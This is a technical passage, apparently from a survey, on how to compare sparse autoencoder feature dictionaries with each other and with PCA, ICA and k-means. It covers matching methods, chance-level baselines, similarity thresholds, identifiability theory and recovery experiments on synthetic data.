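Li combines direction, timing and strength in one number. What a feature adds to a token is its strength times its decoder direction, so two features are interchangeable at that layer if they add nearly the same vectors to the same tokens. For directions of length 1, the squared difference between the added vectors, summed over tokens, is

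Σ a² + Σ b² − 2c Σ ab,

where c is the decoder cosine. Dividing by Σ a² gives

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ′,

where r is the overall size of b relative to a, and ρ′ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths (a correlation without subtracting the averages). The error is 0 only if r, c and ρ′ are all 1. With equal sizes and both cosines at 0.95, it is 0.20. If the directions stay just as close but ρ′ falls to 0.7, it rises to 0.67. Li accepts errors up to 0.25, which means that the difference is at most half the size of the first feature's contribution. A further test, which is much slower, compares how the model's output changes when researchers ablate each feature.

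### One partner or many

Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, even if that feature is already matched. One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing exactly.

Suppose one dictionary contains features P and Q and the other contains X and Y, with these cosines:

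| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.7, many-to-one matching from the first dictionary matches both P and Q to X, which shows that this method can count one feature several times. In the other direction, it finds a match for X but none for Y. One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm can break up a good pair to improve the total similarity. Here it pairs P with Y and Q with X, because 0.40 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.30. Only the pair of Q and X passes the threshold, so P goes unmatched even though P and X are the most similar pair in the table.

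For runs of the same method, it usually matters little whether matching is one-to-one or many-to-one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both on SAEs for GPT-2 and found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found that many-to-one matching raised the average similarity only slightly, and that the increase came from features whose closest match was already paired with another feature. Computing time may then be the deciding factor, since a single one-to-one matching for dictionaries of 65,536 features took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor.

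The choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching matters more when the methods divide activations differently. If one SAE feature corresponds to three ICA components, one-to-one matching records one match and leaves two components unmatched. Matching each ICA component to an SAE feature, with repeats allowed, may record three matches, or none if no single component is close enough to the SAE feature. Li looks for such cases by trying to reconstruct one feature's contributions from several features in the other dictionary. One version adds features one at a time, up to eight, always choosing the one that most reduces the error. Another fits a weighted sum of the entire dictionary. This sum has far more freedom to fit the data than a single match, so Li fits it on one set of images and tests it on another.

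### Comparing whole subspaces

Two dictionaries can also cover the same region of activation space without sharing any individual direction. Subspace overlap tests for this. Gerasimov and colleagues find the r-dimensional subspace that best fits a set of directions in one dictionary, and then calculate how much of the other dictionary's directions lies inside it:

subspace overlap = Σ ‖P eⱼ‖² / Σ ‖eⱼ‖²,

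where each eⱼ is a direction in the second dictionary and P projects it onto the subspace. For randomly placed directions, the expected value is r/d, so a subspace of 100 dimensions in a space of 768 should capture 13 percent.

We can't tell from a high overlap which directions within the subspace are features. In the plane with two features, PCA's components and the true features have an overlap of 1, although PCA recovers neither feature. The measure is also useless for a full overcomplete dictionary, which normally spans the whole space. It is informative only for small r or a selected group of features.

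Lan and colleagues use two other measures of whole dictionaries. Representational similarity analysis calculates the distances between all features in each dictionary and checks whether features that are close together in one are also close in the other. Singular value canonical correlation analysis reduces each dictionary to its main dimensions and finds the linear combinations of these that correlate best between dictionaries. Rotating the space doesn't change either score, so both measures can compare different models. But the features must be paired first, and neither measure can count shared features because each returns one score for the whole set.

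### The chance level of a best match

Even a meaningless direction will, by chance, resemble some feature in a large enough dictionary. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The variance is 1/d because a random direction's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and are equal on average. For large d, the cosine approximately follows a normal distribution, and the probability that it exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2).

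Among M random candidates, the expected number with a cosine above t is then M × exp(−dt²/2). The best candidate should lie close to the value of t at which this number falls to 1, which gives

t ≈ √(2 ln(M) / d).

For 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a chance level of 0.16. If the comparison ignores signs, each candidate has two chances to match, so M doubles to 65,536. The chance level rises only to 0.17 because the formula uses the logarithm of M. This approximation is slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.16 for the absolute cosine. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the chance level from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. The derived values are within 0.03 percent of those measured for random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

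The right baseline for a best match is the highest similarity among the same number of random candidates, not the average similarity of two random directions. Jedryszek and Crook give the average absolute cosine as √(2/(πd)), or 0.035 in 512 dimensions. The best of 16,384 random candidates in the same space reaches about 0.20, so a best match of 0.20 is no better than chance, even though it is almost six times the average.

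The dictionaries of trained SAEs can match each other barely better than random directions would. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compared SAEs from different random starts with a geometric null, the score that random directions would get. In runs with limited computing power, decoder similarity stayed within 1.5 percent of the null although reconstruction looked converged. If the null is 0.16, that means an average best match of at most 0.162. Longer training improved the agreement between decoders, but agreement between activations lagged behind. The same abstract also appears under the title *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two are one result. An SAE that has stopped improving at reconstruction may still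 have an essentially arbitrary dictionary, and comparing it with ICA would produce a long list of "SAE-only" features that further training might change.

Liu describes the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the average best-match cosine kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. SAEs trained on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level, but their cosines were probably lower, around 0.5 or 0.6, because chance is only about 0.11 to 0.13 for a few thousand candidates in 1,024 dimensions. Studies should therefore report the cosine together with its chance level.

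A score far above chance can also be an artifact of training. When Liu replaced dead features during training, the average best match jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without replacement. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to any structure the SAEs had learned.

### Why the null has to come from the data

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a method trained to reconstruct them will place more of its dictionary along the high-variance directions. Two dictionaries can then look similar because both concentrate on the same few dimensions.

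This matters more when the spread is more uneven. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions occupies, for SAE features in GPT-2 that rarely recurred between runs. It was 59 to 65 percent of the full 768 dimensions. If all 16,384 directions in such a dictionary were confined to 59 percent of the space, the chance level would rise only from 0.16 to 0.21. Concentration in 20 dimensions would be far more serious, because an unrelated direction there would have an absolute cosine above 0.7 with about 13 of 32,768 random candidates.

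Researchers can build a null from the activations themselves instead of guessing the right number of dimensions. Li trains surrogate SAEs on artificial activations drawn from a bell curve with the same covariance as the real ones (the same variances and correlations between entries). These data keep the dominant directions but contain no sparse features, so any agreement between a real dictionary and a surrogate one must come from the covariance or from the method. This null is especially useful for comparisons with PCA, which uses only the average and the covariance and would return nearly the same components from the artificial data. If an SAE feature matches a PCA component equally well in both datasets, the match is no evidence of a sparse feature.

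At one DINOv2 layer, the surrogate SAEs averaged 376 active features per token and left 7.4 percent of the variance unexplained. SAEs trained on the real activations averaged 76 and left 4.5 percent unexplained. The real activations evidently contain sparse structure that their covariance doesn't capture, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the SAEs identified it correctly.

Li uses two more controls. In the first, Li freezes the decoder at random directions and trains only the encoder, to show how much agreement an encoder can create without meaningful directions. In the second, Li keeps the trained dictionaries but shuffles the pairs, to show whether any two features from that layer would look as similar as the matched ones. Lan and colleagues also shuffle pairs, and call a similarity score significant if fewer than 5 percent of random pairings score at least as high. Their test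 applies to the score for all pairs together, so a significant result doesn't mean that every pair is a good match. Gerasimov and colleagues control for the network's own training by fitting SAEs to an untrained network of the same design.

### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

Many comparisons of SAEs count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues use this rule, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts it from them. Random directions spread evenly in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine this high. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical. They are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for just under half of the other's squared length.

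A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also too low to exclude components that blend two features equally. If two features are 60 degrees apart and PCA returns the direction halfway between them, that component has a cosine of 0.87 with each and counts as a match for both. Even if the features are perpendicular, the halfway direction has a cosine of 0.707 with each and still passes. An equal blend of three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each and fails.

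A higher threshold removes such blends but also rejects imperfect copies of the right feature. Li fitted thresholds to predict when two features have nearly the same effect on a vision model's output, and got 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. These values come from one layer of DINOv2 and may not suit language models, but they suggest that 0.7 is lenient if a match should mean the features are interchangeable.

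No single threshold suits every purpose, so reporting several is safer. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as well as the mean and median cosine. It treats a mean of about 0.35 as low consistency. That would be twice the chance level for 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, but close to chance for a thousand directions in a hundred dimensions. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of recurring features fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than percentages.

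The share of features counted as stable also depends on the number of runs, so two studies with the same threshold can report different shares for the same method. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* calls a feature stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has a match in none, and sets aside the rest. Under this definition, a feature with a 90 percent chance of recurring in any one run will count as stable 81 percent of the time with two other runs, but only 66 percent of the time with four.

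### Dictionaries of different sizes

PCA can return at most 768 components in a 768-dimensional space, while an SAE for the same layer may have 32,768 features. One-to-one matching can therefore pair at most 2.3 percent of the SAE's features with PCA components, regardless of what the SAE has found. Every PCA component could still have a match. The same result could then be described as 2 percent overlap or as the SAE containing everything PCA found, so the matched share has to be reported separately for each dictionary.

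The chance level also depends on the direction of the comparison. A PCA component's best match among 32,768 SAE features has a similarity of about 0.17 by chance, while an SAE feature's best match among only 768 components has about 0.14. Larger dictionaries therefore have a small advantage as targets. Other effects can outweigh this advantage. Paulo and Belrose found that the average similarity between SAEs from different seeds fell as both dictionaries grew, although the chance level rises with dictionary size.

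An average over pairs can hide the surplus altogether. Song and colleagues use a score that pairs as many features as the smaller dictionary contains and averages their absolute cosines:

score = (1/n) × the highest possible total of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over n one-to-one pairs.

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on a constructed case with 80 true features. Each SAE scored 0.95 against the true features, but the SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other. The first score includes only the 80 entries that best match the true features, while the second includes all 160. They attribute the lower score to selection ambiguity, meaning that several entries may fit one true feature about equally well and different runs end up with different ones.

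Dead features can distort the count in the same way. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs, 12.5 percent of all features had matches under the stricter rule, compared with 22.5 percent of the features still alive after training.

### Matching across layers

All layers of the residual stream share one space, so researchers can compare a feature in layer 5 with one in layer 6 by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. A low cosine doesn't prove that the feature has disappeared, because the model may represent the same information along a different direction in layer 6. Correlating the two features' activations can still detect the match. If the features come from components with different dimensions, correlation may be the only option.

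If researchers add up counts from separate layers, a feature that persists through ten layers is counted ten times, which makes a method that favours such features seem much more productive than it is. They can avoid this by linking matching features from layer to layer and counting each chain once.

Searching many layers also makes a good match more likely by chance. Lan and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, which makes 72 combinations for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. To judge the best of these scores, the null must also use its best score over 72 combinations. Lan and colleagues also removed non-concept pairs, whose top tokens were padding, spaces or punctuation, and this raised the scores considerably. They kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. This filtering suits a study of meaningful concepts, but it removes many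 of the poorest matches, so the result doesn't describe the full dictionaries.

### A worked tally

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* gives a complete count for two methods with dictionaries of equal size, both fitted to embeddings of 137,154 posts. The SAE has 128 features, four of which can be active on each post. PCA has 64 components, each split into a positive and a negative half, which also gives 128 features.

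The study measures similarity by the cosine between two features' activations across all posts. To set the threshold, it shuffles each feature's activations among the posts, finds the best one-to-one pairing of the shuffled features, and repeats this many times. A real pair counts as linked if its similarity is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. The links then sort the features into categories:

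- a match, if one SAE feature and one PCA feature are linked only to each other;
- a split, if one SAE feature is linked to several PCA features;
- a merge, if several SAE features are linked to one PCA feature;
- unmatched, if a feature has no link at all.

When several features on one side are linked to several on the other, the study uses the Hungarian algorithm to choose the main pairs and treats the remaining links as splits or merges. Some of the one-to-one matches may come from these many-to-many groups.

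Besides the 76 one-to-one matches between the SAE and PCA, 42 SAE features and 44 PCA features belonged to splits or merges, which leaves the 10 and 8 that had no counterpart. The study repeated the comparison with k-means, a method that sorts the posts into clusters and describes each post by its distance from the cluster centres. The result depends heavily on what happens to the splits and merges:

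| SAE features that count as shared | With PCA | With k-means |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matches only | 76 of 128 (59%) | 83 of 128 (65%) |
| Matches, splits and merges | 118 of 128 (92%) | 122 of 128 (95%) |

PCA fails to reproduce 41 percent of the SAE's features if splits and merges count as misses, but only 8 percent if they count as shared. Counting them as shared is appropriate for testing whether both methods detect a topic, as this study did. For testing whether a particular feature is a basic unit of the model, a split should count as a disagreement, because the two methods draw the boundaries in different places. A merge may also mean only that a PCA component blends two SAE features, as the bisector does.

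The threshold here is much more permissive than a decoder cosine of 0.7. An SAE feature is active on about 3 percent of posts on average, and half of a PCA component on about 50 percent. Since neither takes negative values, their cosine would typically be a little under 0.1 even after shuffling. A pair's cosine only has to exceed the upper end of these shuffled values, so a link shows that two features are related, not that they are nearly identical. With a stricter threshold, some of the 118 shared features would probably lose their matches.

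### Two runs of one method as the baseline

If two dictionaries match better than chance, they have something in common. Showing that two *methods* differ requires more disagreement between them than between two runs of the same method. For example, Paulo and Belrose found that 30 percent of a large SAE's features recurred in a second run. If ICA also shared 30 percent of its features with that SAE, the unmatched 70 percent would not be evidence that the methods differ, because two SAEs disagree just as much.

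The baseline must use the same measure, threshold, dictionary size and amount of training as the comparison between methods. Song and colleagues report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models, but this isn't directly comparable to the 30 percent figure, because 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, 30 percent is the share of features that pass a test, and the SAEs also differ.

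Each method also needs its own baseline for how many features two runs share. Suppose two SAE runs share 70 of every 100 features, two ICA runs share 95, and an SAE shares 68 with ICA. Almost all of the disagreement between the SAE and ICA could come from the SAE's random start. If they shared only 40, a substantial part of the disagreement would need another explanation. PCA has no random start, so researchers have to estimate its baseline by fitting it to different samples of text.

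Likewise, an individual SAE feature that PCA lacks is method-specific only if it reappears when the SAE is retrained. The 10 unmatched SAE features in the r/ChatGPT tally haven't been tested this way, because the comparison covers PCA and k-means but no second SAE. The study describes the small number of unmatched features as consistent with the randomness of training. If a second SAE also failed to reproduce about 10 of the 128 features, the tally would be no evidence that SAEs find topics in these posts that PCA misses.

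## When mathematics says two methods must agree

If two SAEs trained on the same activations return different dictionaries, one of them may have stopped short of the best solution, or the activations may allow several equally good solutions. A problem is identifiable if the data and the objective allow only one solution. When the same underlying features meet the identifiability conditions of two methods, both methods must return those features.

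"Only one answer" never includes order, sign or scale. If the activation is x = A a, where the columns of A are directions and a lists their strengths, doubling a direction and halving its strength changes nothing, and neither does reordering the list. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write this as

A a = (A D⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P D a),

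where P reorders the features and D rescales them. The usual matching procedure removes these differences.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same feature directions and strengths. Researchers can test this on real models because the definition doesn't involve true features. Identifiability is a minimum requirement for recovering the true features, because two different dictionaries can't both match the same true one. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features the SAE finds, because it depends on what the data allow.

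### PCA and ICA

PCA's components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which are the directions that C stretches without turning:

C v = λ v,

where λ is the variance along v. The components are unique up to sign if all the variances differ, λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_d. If two are equal, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally good.

Nearly equal variances also cause problems in practice. Suppose two uncorrelated, normally distributed components have variances of 1.01 and 1.00. A sample of 10,000 tokens will typically show a spurious covariance of about 0.01 between them, which rotates the directions PCA finds by about 30 degrees. With a million tokens, the rotation is about 6 degrees.

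A unique answer can still be the wrong one. If the strengths of the model's features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is

C = Σ Var(aᵢ) fᵢ fᵢᵀ,

and PCA is certain to return the features only if they are perpendicular and have distinct variances. In the earlier plane with two features 60 degrees apart, PCA returns the bisector every time.

For ICA, with x = A s and independent sources s, the solution is unique if at most one source is Gaussian and the columns of A are linearly independent, so there can be no more sources than dimensions. After whitening, two Gaussian sources would form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so their directions couldn't be identified. A single Gaussian source is allowed because only one direction remains for it once the others are identified.

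In the plane with two features, ICA's conditions hold, so it recovers the two feature directions. A two-entry SAE that rebuilds every activation exactly has its lowest penalty at the same directions. ICA and the SAE must therefore agree with each other and disagree with PCA. In language, however, features can be dependent. For example, a feature for French and one for accented letters will often be active together. ICA still returns directions when its sources are dependent, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they match the model's features.

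### Sparse codes for a known dictionary

Sparse coding replaces independence with the assumption that at most k features are active on each token. Suppose first that the dictionary D is known. If two different lists of strengths, z and z′, give the same activation, then

D (z − z′) = 0,

and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. This can only happen if some group of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent group. The strengths are therefore always unique if

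spark(D) > 2k,

a condition that goes back to work by Donoho and Elad in 2003.

The plane with three features has a spark of 3, because f₁ = f₂ + f₃. The strengths are therefore unique if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two can be active (k = 2).

Random directions in 768 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 769, which would allow up to 384 active features. Trained dictionaries aren't random, and calculating the spark of a large one is impractical. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general.

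An easier test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. The strengths are unique if

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

For k = 40, this requires every cosine to be below 0.013. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.2, so the test guarantees uniqueness for at most two active features. Spreading the directions as evenly as possible still leaves a largest cosine of at least 0.033, so the guarantee extends to at most 15. Answers with more active features may still be unique, but this test can't establish that.

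Both conditions assume perfect reconstruction. SAEs always leave some error, so two combinations of features only need to have similar sums to be interchangeable. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z, with a small δ. Applied to the difference between two codes, it means that clearly different codes give clearly different activations. Checking every combination of features is impossible for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations that occur in the data.

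They also prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can have unstable strengths, as in the three-feature plane. In their tests on Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs from different seeds had largely similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.81 between matched pairs, but differed more in which features were active on a given token. The sets of active features overlapped by only 0.40, although this is far above the chance level of about 0.005 for 40 active features out of 4,096.

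Part of the trouble is that SAE strengths normally can't be negative, so trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and something close to its opposite. If two directions are exact opposites, strength 2 on one and strength 1 on the other add up to the same thing as strength 1 on the first alone. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative strengths, so that one direction could replace the pair, the average cosine on Pythia-160M rose to 0.87 and the overlap to 0.63.

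### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to find the directions as well as the strengths. Hillar and Sommer prove that the spark condition is still sufficient if the samples are numerous and varied enough.

The proof is simple if only one feature is active at a time. Each sample then lies along one true direction, so any other dictionary that represents it with a single entry must have an entry along the same line. No two true directions share a line, so m features require m different entries, and a dictionary of size m can contain no others.

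When each token has several active features, the samples first determine the subspaces that those features span. Tokens that combine features P and Q fill one plane, and tokens that combine P and R fill another. The two planes cross in a single line, which is the direction of P. If P and Q always occur together, there is no second plane to separate them. Nelson and colleagues likewise assume that, for every feature, some pairs of tokens share that active feature and no other.

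The number of samples in these proofs can be enormous. If every combination of k features out of m gets k + 1 random samples, the total is

(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k features from m).

The formula gives 2,240 samples for 16 features with three active. For 4,096 features with 40 active, it gives about 10⁹⁸, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of that size on 512 million tokens. That many samples would be sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) show that for a dictionary of r linearly independent directions, a number proportional to r³/(r − k)² suffices if the samples are well spread. With r = 768 and k = 40, that expression is about 855. Their result doesn't cover overcomplete dictionaries, which SAEs usually use.

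Other work relaxes the ideal conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the recovered dictionary if the codes are diverse and the true directions satisfy a spark condition. It also gives a weaker guarantee when the recovered dictionary is larger than the true one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown by identifying the smallest set that explains the data. Its conditions require at least as many samples as features.

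Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. *Beyond SAEs* describes a guarantee for algorithms that alternate between estimating strengths and updating directions, but it holds only if they start close to the true dictionary. SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs can learn different dictionaries even when only one is correct.

### The argument that TopK SAEs inherit these guarantees

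Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. They need three conditions:

1. Every code has at most k active features, which TopK enforces.
2. The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the data include the varied samples that the theorem requires.
3. The encoder E recovers any sparse code f from the activation that the decoder builds from it, so that E(A f) = f.

They call the last condition the round-trip property, and it implies the spark condition. *Position*, an earlier version of the same paper, contains the proof. Suppose some group of at most 2k directions were linearly dependent. One could then split the weights that make them sum to zero into two different codes, f and f′, with at most k nonzero entries each and A f = A f′. The encoder would receive the same activation for both and could return only one code, so the round trip would fail for the other.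 If the round trip always works, no such group exists.

*Position* derives the round trip from perfect reconstruction and reachability. Reachability means that every possible k-sparse code is the encoding of some activation in the dataset. No finite dataset can satisfy this exactly, because the strengths in a code vary continuously.

The usual SAE encoder creates a further obstacle. On a set of active features, it computes W x + b, so an exact round trip for all strengths requires

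wᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and wᵢ · aⱼ = 0

for every two features i and j that can be active together. If any two features can be, W A must equal the identity matrix of size m. But W A passes through a space of d dimensions and has rank at most d, while the identity has rank m. An overcomplete SAE with this encoder therefore can't meet the conditions exactly once k is 2 or more. The published version asks only for an approximate round trip, which the exact theorem doesn't cover.

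This obstacle disappears when only one feature is active at a time, as in the three-feature plane, where a single-step encoder gave exact strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and don't overlap. The paper offers this result as a partial explanation of absorption, because an SAE can recover two overlapping features more easily if it makes them mutually exclusive.

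Real activations probably break several of the other assumptions. The number of active features varies from token to token, and some features may never occur apart. Reconstruction is also imperfect. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.17 on activations scaled to length 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can measure reconstruction and round-trip error but can't verify that the data contain the required samples. They therefore treat high agreement on language models as empirical evidence of consistency, not a formal guarantee. Their argument is a good reason to expect some TopK features to recur, but it can't be used to predict how many.

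### Features that share a small subspace

One subspace with more features than dimensions is enough to make a whole dictionary fail the spark condition. Any r + 1 directions in an r-dimensional subspace are linearly dependent, so three features in one plane reduce the spark to at most 3, even if the thousands of other features are well separated in 768 dimensions. This affects feature strengths mostly on tokens where features from that plane are active.

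If the features in a subspace are usually active together, the directions that a method finds there can be arbitrary. Suppose two features are always active at once, with independent, normally distributed strengths, so their sum forms an elliptical cloud. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can reconstruct every point in the cloud, so a method limited to two active features (k = 2) can't identify the original pair. ICA can't either, because it can't separate normally distributed sources. PCA usually returns the axes of the ellipse, which match the features only if the features are perpendicular. All three methods can therefore find the right plane but return completely different directions within it.

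### Concepts on a curve or circle

The plane in that example contains two separate features, although the activations don't reveal them. Some concepts may not divide into separate directions at all. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into independent parts, such as perhaps latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as might be the case for breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and both are non-zero at almost every point.

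Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They located the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed together. Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic.

An SAE can represent a circle in several ways. Three suitable directions can reconstruct every point without negative activations, but most points then need two active features. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so Engels and colleagues expect a large SAE to spread many directions around the circle, each covering a short arc.

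Suppose a dictionary covers a continuous circle with eight evenly spaced directions, and only the nearest one is active at each point. On average, this leaves about 5 percent of the squared length unexplained. Rotating all eight directions by the same angle doesn't change this error, so every rotation is an equally good dictionary. If a second dictionary's directions fall halfway between those of the first, each has a cosine of 0.92 with its nearest neighbours, but their firing sets have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33. A comparison of decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7 would count every feature as matched, even though the two dictionaries divide the days or months at different places.

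Neither PCA nor ICA can single out particular directions in an evenly filled circle. The variance, which PCA uses, is equal in every direction, and so is any measure of distance from a bell curve, which ICA uses. Rotation leaves the data unchanged, so any objective that depends only on the data gives a set of directions the same score after rotation. Uneven data can break the tie. If the training text mentions Sunday more often than Tuesday, for example, the resulting directions partly reflect how often people write about each day.

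*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studies the general case. A manifold here is a curved structure with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions reconstructs all of it. It tiles the manifold if different features cover different regions. The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found neither clean capture nor clean tiling. Adding features kept improving reconstruction well after they outnumbered the manifold's own dimensions, and the features often overlapped. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they recurred every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

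Where one feature ended and the next began also depended partly on the type of SAE. For the days of the week, TopK SAEs tended to separate regions by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty tended to use flat boundaries, as their designs predict. The paper suggests that equally valid tilings can also explain why features change between runs. This is plausible and consistent with the earlier result that different SAEs agree much better when compared on whole curved structures. Nobody has yet shown how much of the instability in a typical dictionary comes from manifolds rather than rare features or unfinished training.

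### Expected disagreement and misleading agreement

When the conditions for uniqueness fail, two methods will normally disagree. If ICA returns a direction on the calendar circle that an SAE lacks, that is poor evidence that ICA has found something new. Comparing the groups of features that cover the circle is fairer, but researchers need a reliable way to form the groups. For colours, days and temperature, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that decoder cosines failed to recover the known groups, but the probability of one feature being active given that another is active worked well. The test used only three features per concept, so it may be easier than grouping a whole dictionary.

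Disagreement is more informative when the conditions seem to hold, because it then suggests incomplete training or a false assumption. In one example, Nelson and colleagues gave their SAEs a more powerful encoder that calculates feature strengths in five steps. It produced nearly perfect agreement on artificial data. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the squared error from 0.18 to 0.15 but lowered the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.86 to 0.80. They attribute the drop in similarity to difficulties in training.

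Agreement can mislead even when the mathematics guarantees it, as when PCA returns the direction halfway between two features instead of the features' own directions. Agreement between ICA and an SAE should be stronger evidence than agreement between two SAEs, because ICA relies on independence and the SAE on sparsity. It is still limited evidence, because both methods look for directions in the same data. For example, if two features were always active together at equal strength, PCA, ICA and the SAE would all return the direction halfway between them.

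## Experiments in which the true features are known

The uniqueness theorems assume ideal data and a training run that reaches the best solution, so they give little idea of how often an actual SAE recovers the true features. Researchers can measure this if they build in the features themselves. One approach generates artificial activations from a chosen dictionary, without a neural network, so the researchers know each feature's direction and strength in advance. The other trains a small network on a task that requires certain features. The researchers then know what the network computes, but they still have to work out how it represents those features.

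### Activations generated from a dictionary

*Beyond SAEs* tests seven methods on generated activations under sixteen conditions. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum of about sixty features. The features point in random directions and occur independently of each other, and their strengths vary around 1 by about 0.25. The true dictionary has 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 features, which is four to sixteen times the number of dimensions.

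The conditions also differ in how unequal the feature frequencies are. The feature with frequency rank r is active with probability proportional to 1/r^β, where β is 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. At β = 0, every feature in the largest dictionary is active on 0.49 percent of activations. At β = 1, the six most common features are always active and the rarest is active on about one activation in 2,000.

Six of the methods are SAEs, including the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. MP-SAE chooses features one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what is still missing from the reconstruction. iSAE, the design by Nelson and colleagues, allows negative strengths and penalises dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same activation. The remaining method, the team's own Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder and searches for the best strengths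 separately for every activation.

The researchers trained each method from three seeds, with five passes over a million activations. They then paired the learned directions one-to-one with the true ones. The average cosine of the pairs measures how well a method recovered the directions, and the average correlation between true and estimated strengths measures how well it recovered the strengths. With equal frequencies, recovery collapses as the dictionary grows:

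| True features | ReLU SAE: cosine with true directions | TopK SAE: cosine with true directions | TopK SAE: share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The best match among 12,288 random directions in this space has a cosine of about 0.14, so the TopK dictionary in the last row is only slightly better than a random one, even though it explains 40 percent of the variance.

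Unequal frequencies usually make recovery harder, but not always. With 3,072 features, raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the TopK cosine from 0.98 to 0.76 and the ReLU cosine from 0.98 to 0.33. With 12,288 features, the same change increases the TopK cosine from 0.18 to 0.36, possibly because some features become common enough for the SAE to learn them early, which leaves less unexplained activity to interfere with the others.

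ConSDL recovered the features' directions and strengths almost perfectly in all sixteen conditions. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the features, so the SAEs failed because of how they were designed or trained. ConSDL might not do as well elsewhere, because its inventors ran the comparison and tuned its sparsity penalty for each condition, and the artificial data fit its assumptions exactly.

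### Why a single encoder pass is less accurate

For a fixed dictionary D, the best strengths for an activation x are those that minimise

½‖x − D z‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), with no zᵢ below zero.

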